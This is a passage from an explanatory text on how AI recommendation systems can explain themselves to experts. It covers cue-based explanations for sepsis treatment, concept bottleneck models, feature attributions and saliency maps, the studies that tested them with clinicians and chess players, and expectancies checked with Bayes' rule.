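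In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) analysed the commentary on ten tournament games. They classified 1,024 explanations by the question each one answered, and some answered several.

| Question | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | 595 | 58% |
| What could happen? | 376 | 37% |
| How should one play here? | 233 | 23% |
| How good was that action? | 112 | 11% |
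| Why did the player do that? | 27 | 3% |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 | under 1% |

The commentators almost always kept a display open that showed what each player was building. They opened the list of each player's units 51 times, usually because a fight was about to start. They switched 36 times to a view of only what one player could see, mostly to judge how much that player's scouts had discovered. They opened summaries of performance, such as income or total losses, only 18 times.

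Many of their remarks are cues in the same sense as the nurses' signs. One commentator pointed out "a really quick third" base. The early timing suggests that the player is investing in the economy rather than in soldiers. Another knew that a certain early attack wasn't coming because a worker unit had left some time before. The commentators were often vague about numbers, saying that a player had a lot of marines and not enough of something else, but they usually gave exact figures for workers, which matter more individually.

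People may still want to know why. Dodge and colleagues think that the commentators used an easier substitute by saying what was happening and what it could lead to, which let the audience work out the reason. They also point out that the commentators had little time, and that well-informed fans may not have needed more. The commentators could see both sides of the map and were talking to spectators who had nothing to decide. A commander who has to approve a plan has less information and more reason to ask why. Still, the commentary shows that experts can convey a good deal of strategy by choosing which facts to mention.

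### A cue explanation for the sepsis advice

Suppose the invented patient's chart shows how the blood pressure and the need for oxygen changed with each half-litre of fluid. A cue explanation for "norepinephrine, no more fluid" could then read:

> The last half-litre barely raised the blood pressure, and the patient has needed more oxygen since it went in. The fever and cough are no worse. In someone with heart failure, this looks more like fluid backing up into the lungs than worsening pneumonia.

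A list of the inputs behind the same advice might read "mean arterial pressure 58, fluid given 2,000 ml, oxygen 50%, age 68, heart failure yes". A feature attribution, such as a set of Shapley values, would add a number to each input for how much it contributed to the advice. The doctor already knows these inputs. The cue explanation gives only a few of them, along with how they changed and what they mean together.

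The doctor can check this at the bedside by looking at the neck veins or listening to the lungs. The doctor may also be able to explain a cue away, as the neonatal nurses did. If the patient needed more oxygen only while lying flat for a scan, the case for stopping fluid is much weaker.

### A pattern that no expert sees

Premature infants with early sepsis often have a heart rate that varies less than normal, with brief slowings, many of them too small to set off an alarm. Moorman (2022), in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, points out that nobody can see this pattern by glancing at a bedside monitor. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring*, a 2025 review, reports that heart-rate variability can fall before clinical signs appear.

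Moorman's group at the University of Virginia used the pattern to estimate an infant's chance of developing sepsis in the next 24 hours. In a large randomised trial published in 2011, showing staff this estimate reduced deaths by more than 20%. The display came with no alarms, thresholds or required actions.

The heart-rate pattern was an excellent input, but it was not a cue as defined here, because no expert could observe it. The estimate on the screen seems to have become a cue once clinicians learned what a rise meant, since Moorman reports that they often act on its trend more than its level. Instruments have always supplied cues in this way, as they did for the cruiser commander in the Persian Gulf, who couldn't see a radar lock with his own eyes.

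The trial is also good evidence that not every output needs cues, since a bare number saved lives. But staff only learned from the number which infant to worry about, and they could then examine the infant and decide on treatment themselves. A recommendation such as "no more fluid" already contains the decision, so a doctor who disagrees needs to see the cues behind it. Moorman found that even with risk estimates, clinicians wanted to know why the risk was rising.

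If a treatment recommendation depended on such a pattern, an honest explanation would include the fact that the program had detected something in the heartbeat that a person can't see, and how reliable that sign has been. Saying "the infant looks unwell" instead would lead the nurse to check something the program never measured.

### A cue that never reaches the data

The opposite problem is that a nurse can see how the infant looks, but the program may have no record of it. Many hospitals use early warning scores to find patients who are getting worse. The best-known one combines vital signs, oxygen levels, the need for oxygen and mental status. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (2026) links avoidable deaths that still occur to delays in recognising other signs, such as changes in a patient's appearance and behaviour. The United Kingdom introduced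 Martha's Rule after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis when staff had not acted on her family's concerns. The rule lets anyone who is alarmed, including a relative, call for an urgent review.

Nurses have trouble conveying such cues even to other people. According to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026), they struggle to justify their concern when the cues are subtle and the vital signs haven't changed. *When Nurses Worry* (2025) warns that systems based on physiological measurements can miss patterns that nurses recognise because they know the patient.

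One solution is to infer the nurse's concern from the nurse's behaviour. *Nurses as guardians of time* (2026) describes the CONCERN system, which turns patterns in nurses' record-keeping into a risk score. A worried nurse might check on a patient more often than the schedule requires. This gives the model indirect evidence of the nurse's concern, but it makes a poor explanation at the bedside, because the nurse already knows about the extra checks. The same explanation could be useful to a doctor elsewhere in the hospital. Moorman describes a similar problem with models built on hospital records, where much of the predictive power came from what doctors had ordered on the day of admission. The predictions of such a model may reflect what the doctors already suspected.

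If a system has no data on a cue, its explanation cannot give that cue as a reason for the recommendation, but it can list the cue as missing. If the invented patient's neck veins are flat, the doctor has a reason to question the advice to stop fluid. Knowing that the calculation left out neck veins would help the doctor, because the flat veins would then count as new evidence against the advice.

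### Building named concepts into a model

A language model could easily write the cue explanation above, but it is harder to build a system whose recommendation depends on those cues. One approach is the concept bottleneck model. Its first stage estimates from the raw input *x* which of a fixed set of named concepts are present, *c* = *g*(*x*). Its second stage calculates the output from those concepts alone, *y* = *f*(*c*). For the invented patient, the concepts might include "pressure no longer rises with fluid". A doctor who disagreed could switch that concept off and see whether the recommendation changed.

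*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 705 members of the public. Some used concepts such as "time pressure" to help them judge whether emails were fraudulent. Others used concepts such as "striped chest" to help them tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

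| Share of correct answers | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Overall, people did not do significantly better when they saw the concepts than when they saw the answer alone. The concepts did help when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. With the sparrows, people who changed at least one concept during the study reached 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, but they may simply have been more motivated. About a third of those who could change concepts never did.

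Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people interact with them. The second condition is a problem for cues like the look of the infant. Experienced nurses might agree on that look much more than members of the public agree on the tone of an email, but these studies included no experts. Bogani and colleagues describe one 2025 experiment by Furby and colleagues in which people with dermatology expertise used such a model. All of them received the concepts, so the experiment couldn't show whether the concepts helped.

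Recommending an action raises the further question of which concepts a program needs. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that a concept is worth including if, without it, the program would confuse situations that call for different actions. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The distance between two situations is then the largest difference that any action makes:

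*D*(*s*, *s*′) = max over *a* of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*′, *a*)|

Two patients may have the same blood pressure and need for oxygen, although another litre of fluid would help one and harm the other. The method treats these patients as far apart because the same treatment affects them so differently. If no concept distinguishes them, the program has to give both the same advice. The method therefore looks for a small set of concepts that gives any two distant situations different descriptions.

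Raman and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward this simplification can lose. If *ε* is the largest distance between any two situations that share a description, and *γ* is the factor by which the program discounts each later step, the loss is at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*)². With the factor of 0.99 from the vasopressin study, the limit is 20,000*ε*, so the guarantee would be very weak for a treatment policy of that kind.

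In practice the method did better than the guarantee suggests. It was tested in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, without clinicians, where the program chose insulin doses. Its reward was 44% higher than that of the best simpler way of choosing concepts. But each concept was a threshold on one of six variables, such as whether blood glucose was above a certain value, which is mostly just an input split into two ranges. A threshold on how fast glucose is changing comes closer to a cue, though it still lacks the context of the other signs.

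Experts may also not use the concepts that predict best. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2024) therefore generate several sets of predictive concepts and let an expert choose among them. On health records, their method found four of five concepts that the researchers had defined in advance but not given to it. Letting experts choose should make the explanation easier to understand. They could also reject a concept that is unfamiliar but right, as some of the neonatal nurses' cues once were.

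### Comparing the patient with similar cases

A system could also show the doctor similar cases instead of naming the cues. It would find past patients who resembled this one and show how they had fared with more fluid and with norepinephrine. The doctor could then identify the cues by noticing what was typical of the group and what was unusual about this patient.

Fire officers rarely recalled a particular past fire, and mostly matched what they saw to a general picture formed from many fires. This suggests that a well-chosen group of patients would suit experts better than a single similar patient. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* describes a system that takes a step in this direction. It sorts patients into groups and recommends treatment. The system was evaluated on records of past patients, which can't show whether the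 groups would help a doctor decide.

Two patients can match on every recorded value and still look quite different to a doctor standing beside them. Their outcomes can also mislead. If past doctors gave more fluid mainly to patients who looked able to tolerate it, those patients would tend to do well, and comparing similar patients would make fluid seem safer than it is for a patient with a failing heart.

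## Feature attributions and saliency maps

Feature attributions are numbers that show how much each input contributed to a model's output. They are easier to add than named concepts, which developers have to build into a model from the start, because developers can calculate attributions for almost any existing model. A saliency map shows these numbers as colours over an image, game board or screen.

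Attributions are common in medical AI. The vasopressin study used the SHAP method to identify the variables that most influenced its rule, according to *ABC’S of AI* (2026), which proposes a framework to help clinicians interpret AI studies.

### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Gradients can mislead when a model's confidence score is already near its maximum. Slightly lowering the blood pressure input then barely changes the output, so the gradient is close to zero even if low pressure is the main reason for the advice. Integrated gradients refines the method by adding up the gradients at many points between a baseline, such as an all-black image, and the real input. SmoothGrad averages the scores for many copies of the input with random noise added, which gives a cleaner map.

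Perturbation methods make a bigger change to the input. They hide or alter part of it, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. For example, the program can remove a piece from a chessboard or blur a small patch of the screen in a video game.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, such as

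output ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁ × blood pressure + *w*₂ × oxygen need

and uses the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ as scores. The formula may be accurate for patients very like this one and badly wrong for others.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the prize. Suppose there are *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the model receives only the inputs in a group *S*. The Shapley value of input *i* is

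*φ*ᵢ = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every group *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group. In words, the formula adds the input to every possible group of the others, records how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. The 14 measurements in the vasopressin study would form 16,384 groups, which is why programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample.

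### A pattern split in two

Suppose that the invented sepsis system has only two inputs, and that its probability of recommending norepinephrine depends on them like this:

| Inputs supplied | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.50 |
| Rising oxygen need | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

With two inputs, the formula gives equal weight to adding an input first and adding it second:

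blood pressure: ½ (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.30

oxygen need: ½ (0.40 − 0.30) + ½ (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.20

The two attributions add up to 0.50, the rise from 0.30 to 0.80. But low blood pressure alone adds only 0.20, and a rising oxygen need alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.20 arises only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them.

An intensive-care doctor would look for that combination. Low blood pressure on its own might call for more fluid, but not if the patient also needs more and more oxygen. Scores such as "blood pressure 0.30, oxygen need 0.20" don't show how the meaning of one cue depends on the other.

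A second model could have probabilities of 0.30, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80 in the same four rows. It adds a fixed amount for each input regardless of the other, yet its attributions are also 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose the doctor learns that the oxygen reading was wrong. Subtracting its attribution of 0.20 from 0.80 gives 0.60, which is correct for the second model. In the first model, the probability drops to 0.50, so a fairly clear recommendation becomes a toss-up. The doctor can't tell from the attributions which model is running.

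The arithmetic is correct, but any method that credits only single inputs has to assign the shared 0.20 to one or more of them. Some newer methods also score pairs and would list the 0.20 separately, though this makes explanations long, since 14 inputs form 91 pairs.

### Maps that hardly depended on the model

In the late 2010s, researchers began to check whether attributions described the models they were supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for image classifiers. The first replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that depends on the model should change completely. The second trains a new copy of the model on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. If the map for a picture still looks the same, it can't explain how the original model connects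 pictures to labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed however much of the model the researchers scrambled. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything.

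With integrated gradients, scrambling the model changed which areas counted for and against the label, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake a useless model's map for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later defended some of the methods that had failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, finding that the results depended on the images and the task. When the researchers built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The tests therefore can't establish in general which methods are good or bad. Adebayo and colleagues' warning about judging a map by its looks still stands, and it matters for experts because they are likely to find a map convincing if it highlights what they would have looked at themselves.

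### The same scores from opposite models

The two invented models with identical attributions are a simple example of a general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for a baseline, as the scores of 0.30 and 0.20 did. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects from each input, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

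Suppose a doctor wants to know whether the model would recommend norepinephrine more or less strongly if the blood pressure were slightly higher. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any score the blood pressure might receive, there is one model with that score whose output would rise and another whose output would fall. The reason is that the score also reflects how the model behaves for very different patients, in the baseline. If sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting one kind of behaviour, and specificity the chance of correctly detecting the other, then in the worst case

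sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which a coin flip also achieves.

The theorem applies to any family of models flexible enough to include such pairs, as most neural networks are. It doesn't apply to simple linear models, which these methods describe correctly. It also covers every model a network could represent, and real training might produce models that the methods describe better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed single inputs slightly and compared the effects with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, the form hospital records mostly take. Every method was near chance on images, though the effect of a single pixel is an unusual thing to ask about.

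They propose instead deciding what one wants to know about the model, then running it repeatedly to find out. A doctor who wonders whether the oxygen reading matters could have the system recalculate without it. In the worked example, the probability would drop to 0.50. One of the professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed already worked this way.

Later proofs concern correlated inputs, which are common in septic patients because blood pressure, lactate and drug doses tend to move together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring inputs one at a time can fail even for very simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated inputs. It suggests scoring whole groups instead, which is a step towards cues, although somebody still has to work out what each group means. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can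 be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once. The proof starts from the fact that several models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different inputs. A hospital that retrains its system could therefore find that lactate has replaced blood pressure as the top reason, although neither the patient nor the advice has changed.

### Testing the stories people tell about maps

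Game-playing programs choose a long series of actions, as a treatment policy does, but are much easier to experiment on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to study a program that played Pong, a simple video tennis game. They had thought that the program lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the maps highlighted almost nothing except the program's own paddle, and they concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that nearly always won the point.

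That is one possible reading of the program's saliency maps, but there are others. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how researchers had used saliency maps for such programs. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, all based on the assumption that the bright areas showed what the program was focusing on. Only three of the claims came with further evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind by changing the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can score heavily by opening a tunnel through them. The map was bright around tunnels, which fitted a popular belief that the program had learned to aim at them. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or reflected the scene, the brightness didn't move with the tunnel. It seemed to depend largely on the tunnel's position on the screen.

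In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, measurements showed almost no relationship between an enemy's brightness on the saliency map and its distance from the player, although people had thought nearby enemies were brighter. The displayed score was also bright nearly all the time. When the researchers altered it, the program played worse, often because it died early, but the map changed very little. The map had correctly highlighted an input that a good player would ignore, but it didn't show what the program used the score for or how much harm a false score would do.

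Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting ideas about how a program works, but that those ideas then need testing. A researcher can run the tests, but a doctor who has to prescribe within minutes must interpret the map without them.

### Intensive-care doctors and feature importance

The human experiment closest to the invented case used the AI Clinician, a learned treatment policy that recommends doses of fluid and norepinephrine for sepsis. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) recruited 86 intensive-care doctors, 31 of them senior, for *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Working on a computer, each doctor prescribed the next hour's doses of both drugs for 16 patients, four of them for practice. For each patient, the doctor saw the medical data either alone or with the doses other doctors had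 given in similar cases, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the prescribed doses.

| Information added to the patient data | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
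| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice clearly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation did not change how much it influenced them on average. Doctors in training rated the explanations 2.2 out of 5 for usefulness, and senior doctors 2.0. Doctors who found them useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice.

The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and has a recommended dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which a patient was closest to the group's average, closest first. This ranking differs from SHAP and the other scores described above. A measurement could head the list because the patient was typical in that respect, even if it had little to do with the dose. Several doctors commented that the variables didn't seem physiologically plausible. The result counts against this list,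 and less strongly against attributions in general.

The study also could not distinguish good advice from bad, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. Explanations could have led doctors to follow good advice more and bad advice less without changing the average shift. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by including obviously dangerous recommendations.

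Nineteen intensive-care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician assessed six patients and prescribed doses, then saw the AI's doses on a large screen and could change their own. The AI's advice was unsafe for two of the six patients. Four explanations appeared around the advice: the top five inputs, influential past cases, the predicted effect on mortality, and a description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

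The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. They also looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. The physicians may have checked the dose against their own idea of what the patient needed, and had little use for the explanation. The experiment can't establish this, partly because the explanations were the same for safe and unsafe advice, so they weren't written to show what was wrong with the unsafe advice.

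AI advice can strongly influence doctors even without these explanations. In a simulation described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion.

### Heat maps of biased models

A saliency map should be most valuable when it shows that a model is relying on something irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants). Each reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 were randomly assigned to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions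 alone. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays.

The researchers had trained some of the models to be biased. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and is unrelated to pneumonia.

On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not prevent the drop.

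Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. In this experiment, they had to notice that a bright patch lay on bone, realise that the bone looked old, and conclude that the model was responding to the patient's age. A written statement such as "The prediction rests mainly on the patient being over 80" would have saved them all three steps. The experiment didn't test such a statement, so it doesn't show whether one would have worked.

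More recent evidence on medical images also shows little gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, judged only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered to be at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

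These are diagnoses, and there is no obvious reason to expect a heat map to do better with a treatment plan, where the expert also has to judge what would happen next.

### Scoring pairs of inputs for insulin doses

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the two weaknesses of feature attributions most likely to bother a doctor. They used an extension of Shapley values that also scores pairs of inputs, then had three specialists review the explanations and added rules that pushed the scores toward agreement with medical knowledge.

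In one of their examples, a patient's insulin before lunch had been cut from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 millimoles per litre. To a diabetes specialist, the two facts together suggest that the cut was too big. The original method counted the pair as a reason for less insulin, and the revised one as a reason for more. But the rule changed only the explanation, not the recommended dose. If the model really had treated the pair as a reason for less insulin, the revised explanation hid an error from the doctor.

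Eight clinicians then recommended doses for 40 patients in three rounds, first alone, next with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. The researchers used the doses of three specialists as the standard.

| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| With AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
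| With AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Since everyone saw the explanations last, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same patients for the third time. The clinicians with one to three years of experience gained from the full system, while the "senior" group, who had about four to seven years, hardly changed. Both groups had far less experience than the fire officers Klein and colleagues interviewed.

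For ten patients, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with nonsense made by shuffling inputs and scores. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were affected most. This suggests that the content of the explanations influenced at least some clinicians' decisions, which is encouraging if the explanations are good but harmful if they are bad. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) describes a related danger, the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice.

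### Maps that helped chess players

The best result for saliency comes from chess. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports that existing maps often highlighted pieces that had nothing to do with the move. If a program measures a piece's importance by removing it, removing the queen changes the value of almost every move, so the map highlights the queen even when it plays no part in the idea behind the chosen move.

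Their method, SARFA, asks two questions about each piece. If the piece disappears, how much does the recommended move lose compared with the other moves? Call this Δ*p*. And how much do the other moves change in value relative to one another? A standard measure of that change, *D*, gives *K* = 1/(1 + *D*), which is near 1 when they hardly change. The score is

2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

which is high only if both parts are high. For example, a piece with Δ*p* = 0.6 scores 0.75 if the other moves are unaffected (*D* = 0), but 0.30 if they change a lot (*D* = 4).

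Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 good club players, rated between 1600 and 2000. Some puzzles came without a saliency map, and the rest came with one from SARFA, from Greydanus and colleagues' method, or from a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 41% | 71 seconds |
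| Iyer and colleagues | 25% | 102 seconds |

The well-designed map, SARFA, helped players a good deal, while the other two made them do worse than they did with no map. SARFA probably worked partly because chess pieces already mean something to players. Highlighting the knight that protects a bishop comes close to pointing out a cue, whereas highlighting a patch of pixels or a single blood test rarely does.

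But the players were looking for the right move, and the maps came from a program that had already found it, so a SARFA map was a hint towards the solution. Someone who receives a recommendation instead has to decide whether the proposed move is any good. If the engine had picked a poor move, SARFA would have highlighted the pieces that made it look attractive, and the experiment doesn't show whether players would have noticed the mistake.

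### Saliency against reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with a display of what a program expected to gain. They built a simple war game in which the program had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 points. It had learned to predict six kinds of reward separately, such as points for destroying an enemy fort and penalties for damaging a friendly one. Its total for an action *a* in situation *s* was the sum over the kinds *c*:

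*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

A bar for each kind of reward let people see why the program preferred one attack to another. The researchers divided 124 students with no background in AI into four groups, which saw the bars, saliency maps, both or neither. The students predicted each attack before seeing its explanation, and at the end they described how the program chose its attacks.

Students who saw both displays gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Taken separately, the bars had a significant effect and the maps had a borderline one. Students also noticed different things depending on the display. The program had mistakenly learned to expect large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight students who noticed this error had seen the bars. Of the 15 students who noticed that the program behaved differently when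 it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 points, students with both displays predicted worst and students with neither predicted best, apparently because a simple rule such as "it attacks the weakest enemy" was enough. Students with both displays also ran out of time more often, 17 times compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The students were not experts, and the game was far simpler than a real campaign, but a doctor or commander with only a few minutes to decide has even more reason to avoid a display crowded with scores.

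### A tool for developers, and sometimes for doctors

Several of the explanations that failed at the bedside would have been useful to developers in the laboratory. The heat maps on bone and the bright score in Amidar both showed that a model was using something it shouldn't. A developer who sees this can hide the score or balance the ages in the training data, retrain the model and see what changes. Developers have days and thousands of records to check each suspected problem, so even an unreliable list of them is useful.

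A doctor can occasionally use an attribution in the same way. Suppose the AI recommends norepinephrine and no more fluid, and the attribution puts nearly all the weight on a blood pressure reading of 58. The doctor then knows to check that reading before acting. The true pressure is even lower if the sensor has slipped below the level of the patient's heart, and may be fine if the sensor is too high.

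## Expectancies: what should happen next if the recommendation is right

Once the doctor has checked the sensor and started norepinephrine, the patient's response becomes new evidence about the advice. An explanation can prepare the doctor to judge that response by describing in advance what to expect.

A fully stated expectancy names an event that the expert can observe, a threshold that counts as success, and a time limit. For the invented patient, it could read:

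> If this assessment is right, mean arterial pressure should reach 65 mmHg within 30 minutes of starting norepinephrine at the recommended dose.

The dose belongs in the statement because nurses usually increase it until the pressure reaches its target. On a high enough dose, many patients would reach the target even if the assessment was wrong.

A confidence score such as "70% confident" gives the doctor nothing to watch for. One patient's outcome can't show that the score was wrong, since a system that is right 70% of the time is wrong the other 30%. A hospital could check the scores over hundreds of patients, but that doesn't help the doctor with the current patient.

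A forecast of the final outcome can't be checked in time to act on it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a system that recommends treatment for the next four hours and ranks twelve possible plans by the predicted risk of dying in hospital. A patient who stays for five days goes through 30 such periods, so the final result is very weak evidence about any one decision. One of the displays in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), which 25 intensive-care trainees helped to test, gave the risk that the patient would be on vasopressors after 12 hours. That forecast can be checked sooner, but whether it comes true depends on what the doctors prescribe as well as on how the patient responds.

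### Two fires that did not behave as expected

Two of the incidents Klein and colleagues collected from fire officers show how much an expert can learn when an expected event does not happen.

In one case, a captain led a crew into a burning house and found flames shooting up in a room on the ground floor. They sprayed the flames, which should have cooled the room, but it stayed intensely hot and was strangely quiet. The captain had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. Within about a minute, the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, directly below them, which explained the heat and the quiet. In the fuller of the report's two accounts, the captain was still inside when the floor gave way, looking for a firefighter he thought was missing, and he escaped through a window.

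He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of water didn't fit together as they normally do at a house fire.

In the other incident, an officer aimed his hoses at smoke coming from the front of a plastics factory. If the water had been reaching the seat of the fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. After about 30 seconds it hadn't, and he began to worry that he didn't know where the seat was. The building turned out to have a large rear section, hidden from the street, where the fire was burning fiercely.

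The researchers point out that this description gives the cue, the expected change and the time frame, whereas standard guidance says only that an officer must be able to tell when water is hitting the seat of a fire. But the longer account of the same incident doesn't mention the white smoke, and in it the officer discovers the rear section from the roof, so the smoke may have mattered less than the short version suggests.

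Both officers learned something when an event they expected didn't happen. A novice at the factory would have seen the smoke but had no reason to find its colour odd. The time limit also matters, because smoke that is still dark after five seconds isn't yet a sign of anything unusual.

### How much a missed expectation should change the doctor's mind

Suppose that the assessment behind the sepsis advice has a 0.70 chance of being right. If it is right, the pressure reaches 65 within 30 minutes in 80% of cases. If it is wrong, this happens in 30% of cases. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 such patients, the results would be:

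| | Reaches 65 in time | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Assessment wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

If the pressure fails to reach 65, the patient is one of the 35 in the second column, and the assessment is right for only 14 of those. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

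P(right, given a miss) = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40

If the pressure does reach 65, the chance that the assessment is right rises to 56/65, or about 0.86. A miss therefore changes the doctor's view more than a success does. After a miss, the doctor goes from thinking the assessment is probably right to thinking it is probably wrong.

The calculation needs both percentages, so an explanation that gives only the 80% is not enough. If the pressure also reached 65 in 75% of the patients for whom the assessment was wrong, reaching 65 would raise the chance that the assessment is right only to 0.71, and not reaching it would lower the chance only to 0.65. The doctor would learn almost nothing by waiting. A good expectancy is therefore something likely if the assessment is right and unlikely if it is wrong.

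A rise in blood pressure is also better evidence about the norepinephrine than about the advice to give no more fluid, which is the more doubtful half of the recommendation. A better expectancy for that half might be that the patient's need for oxygen stops rising within a few hours.

### Programs that predict their own consequences

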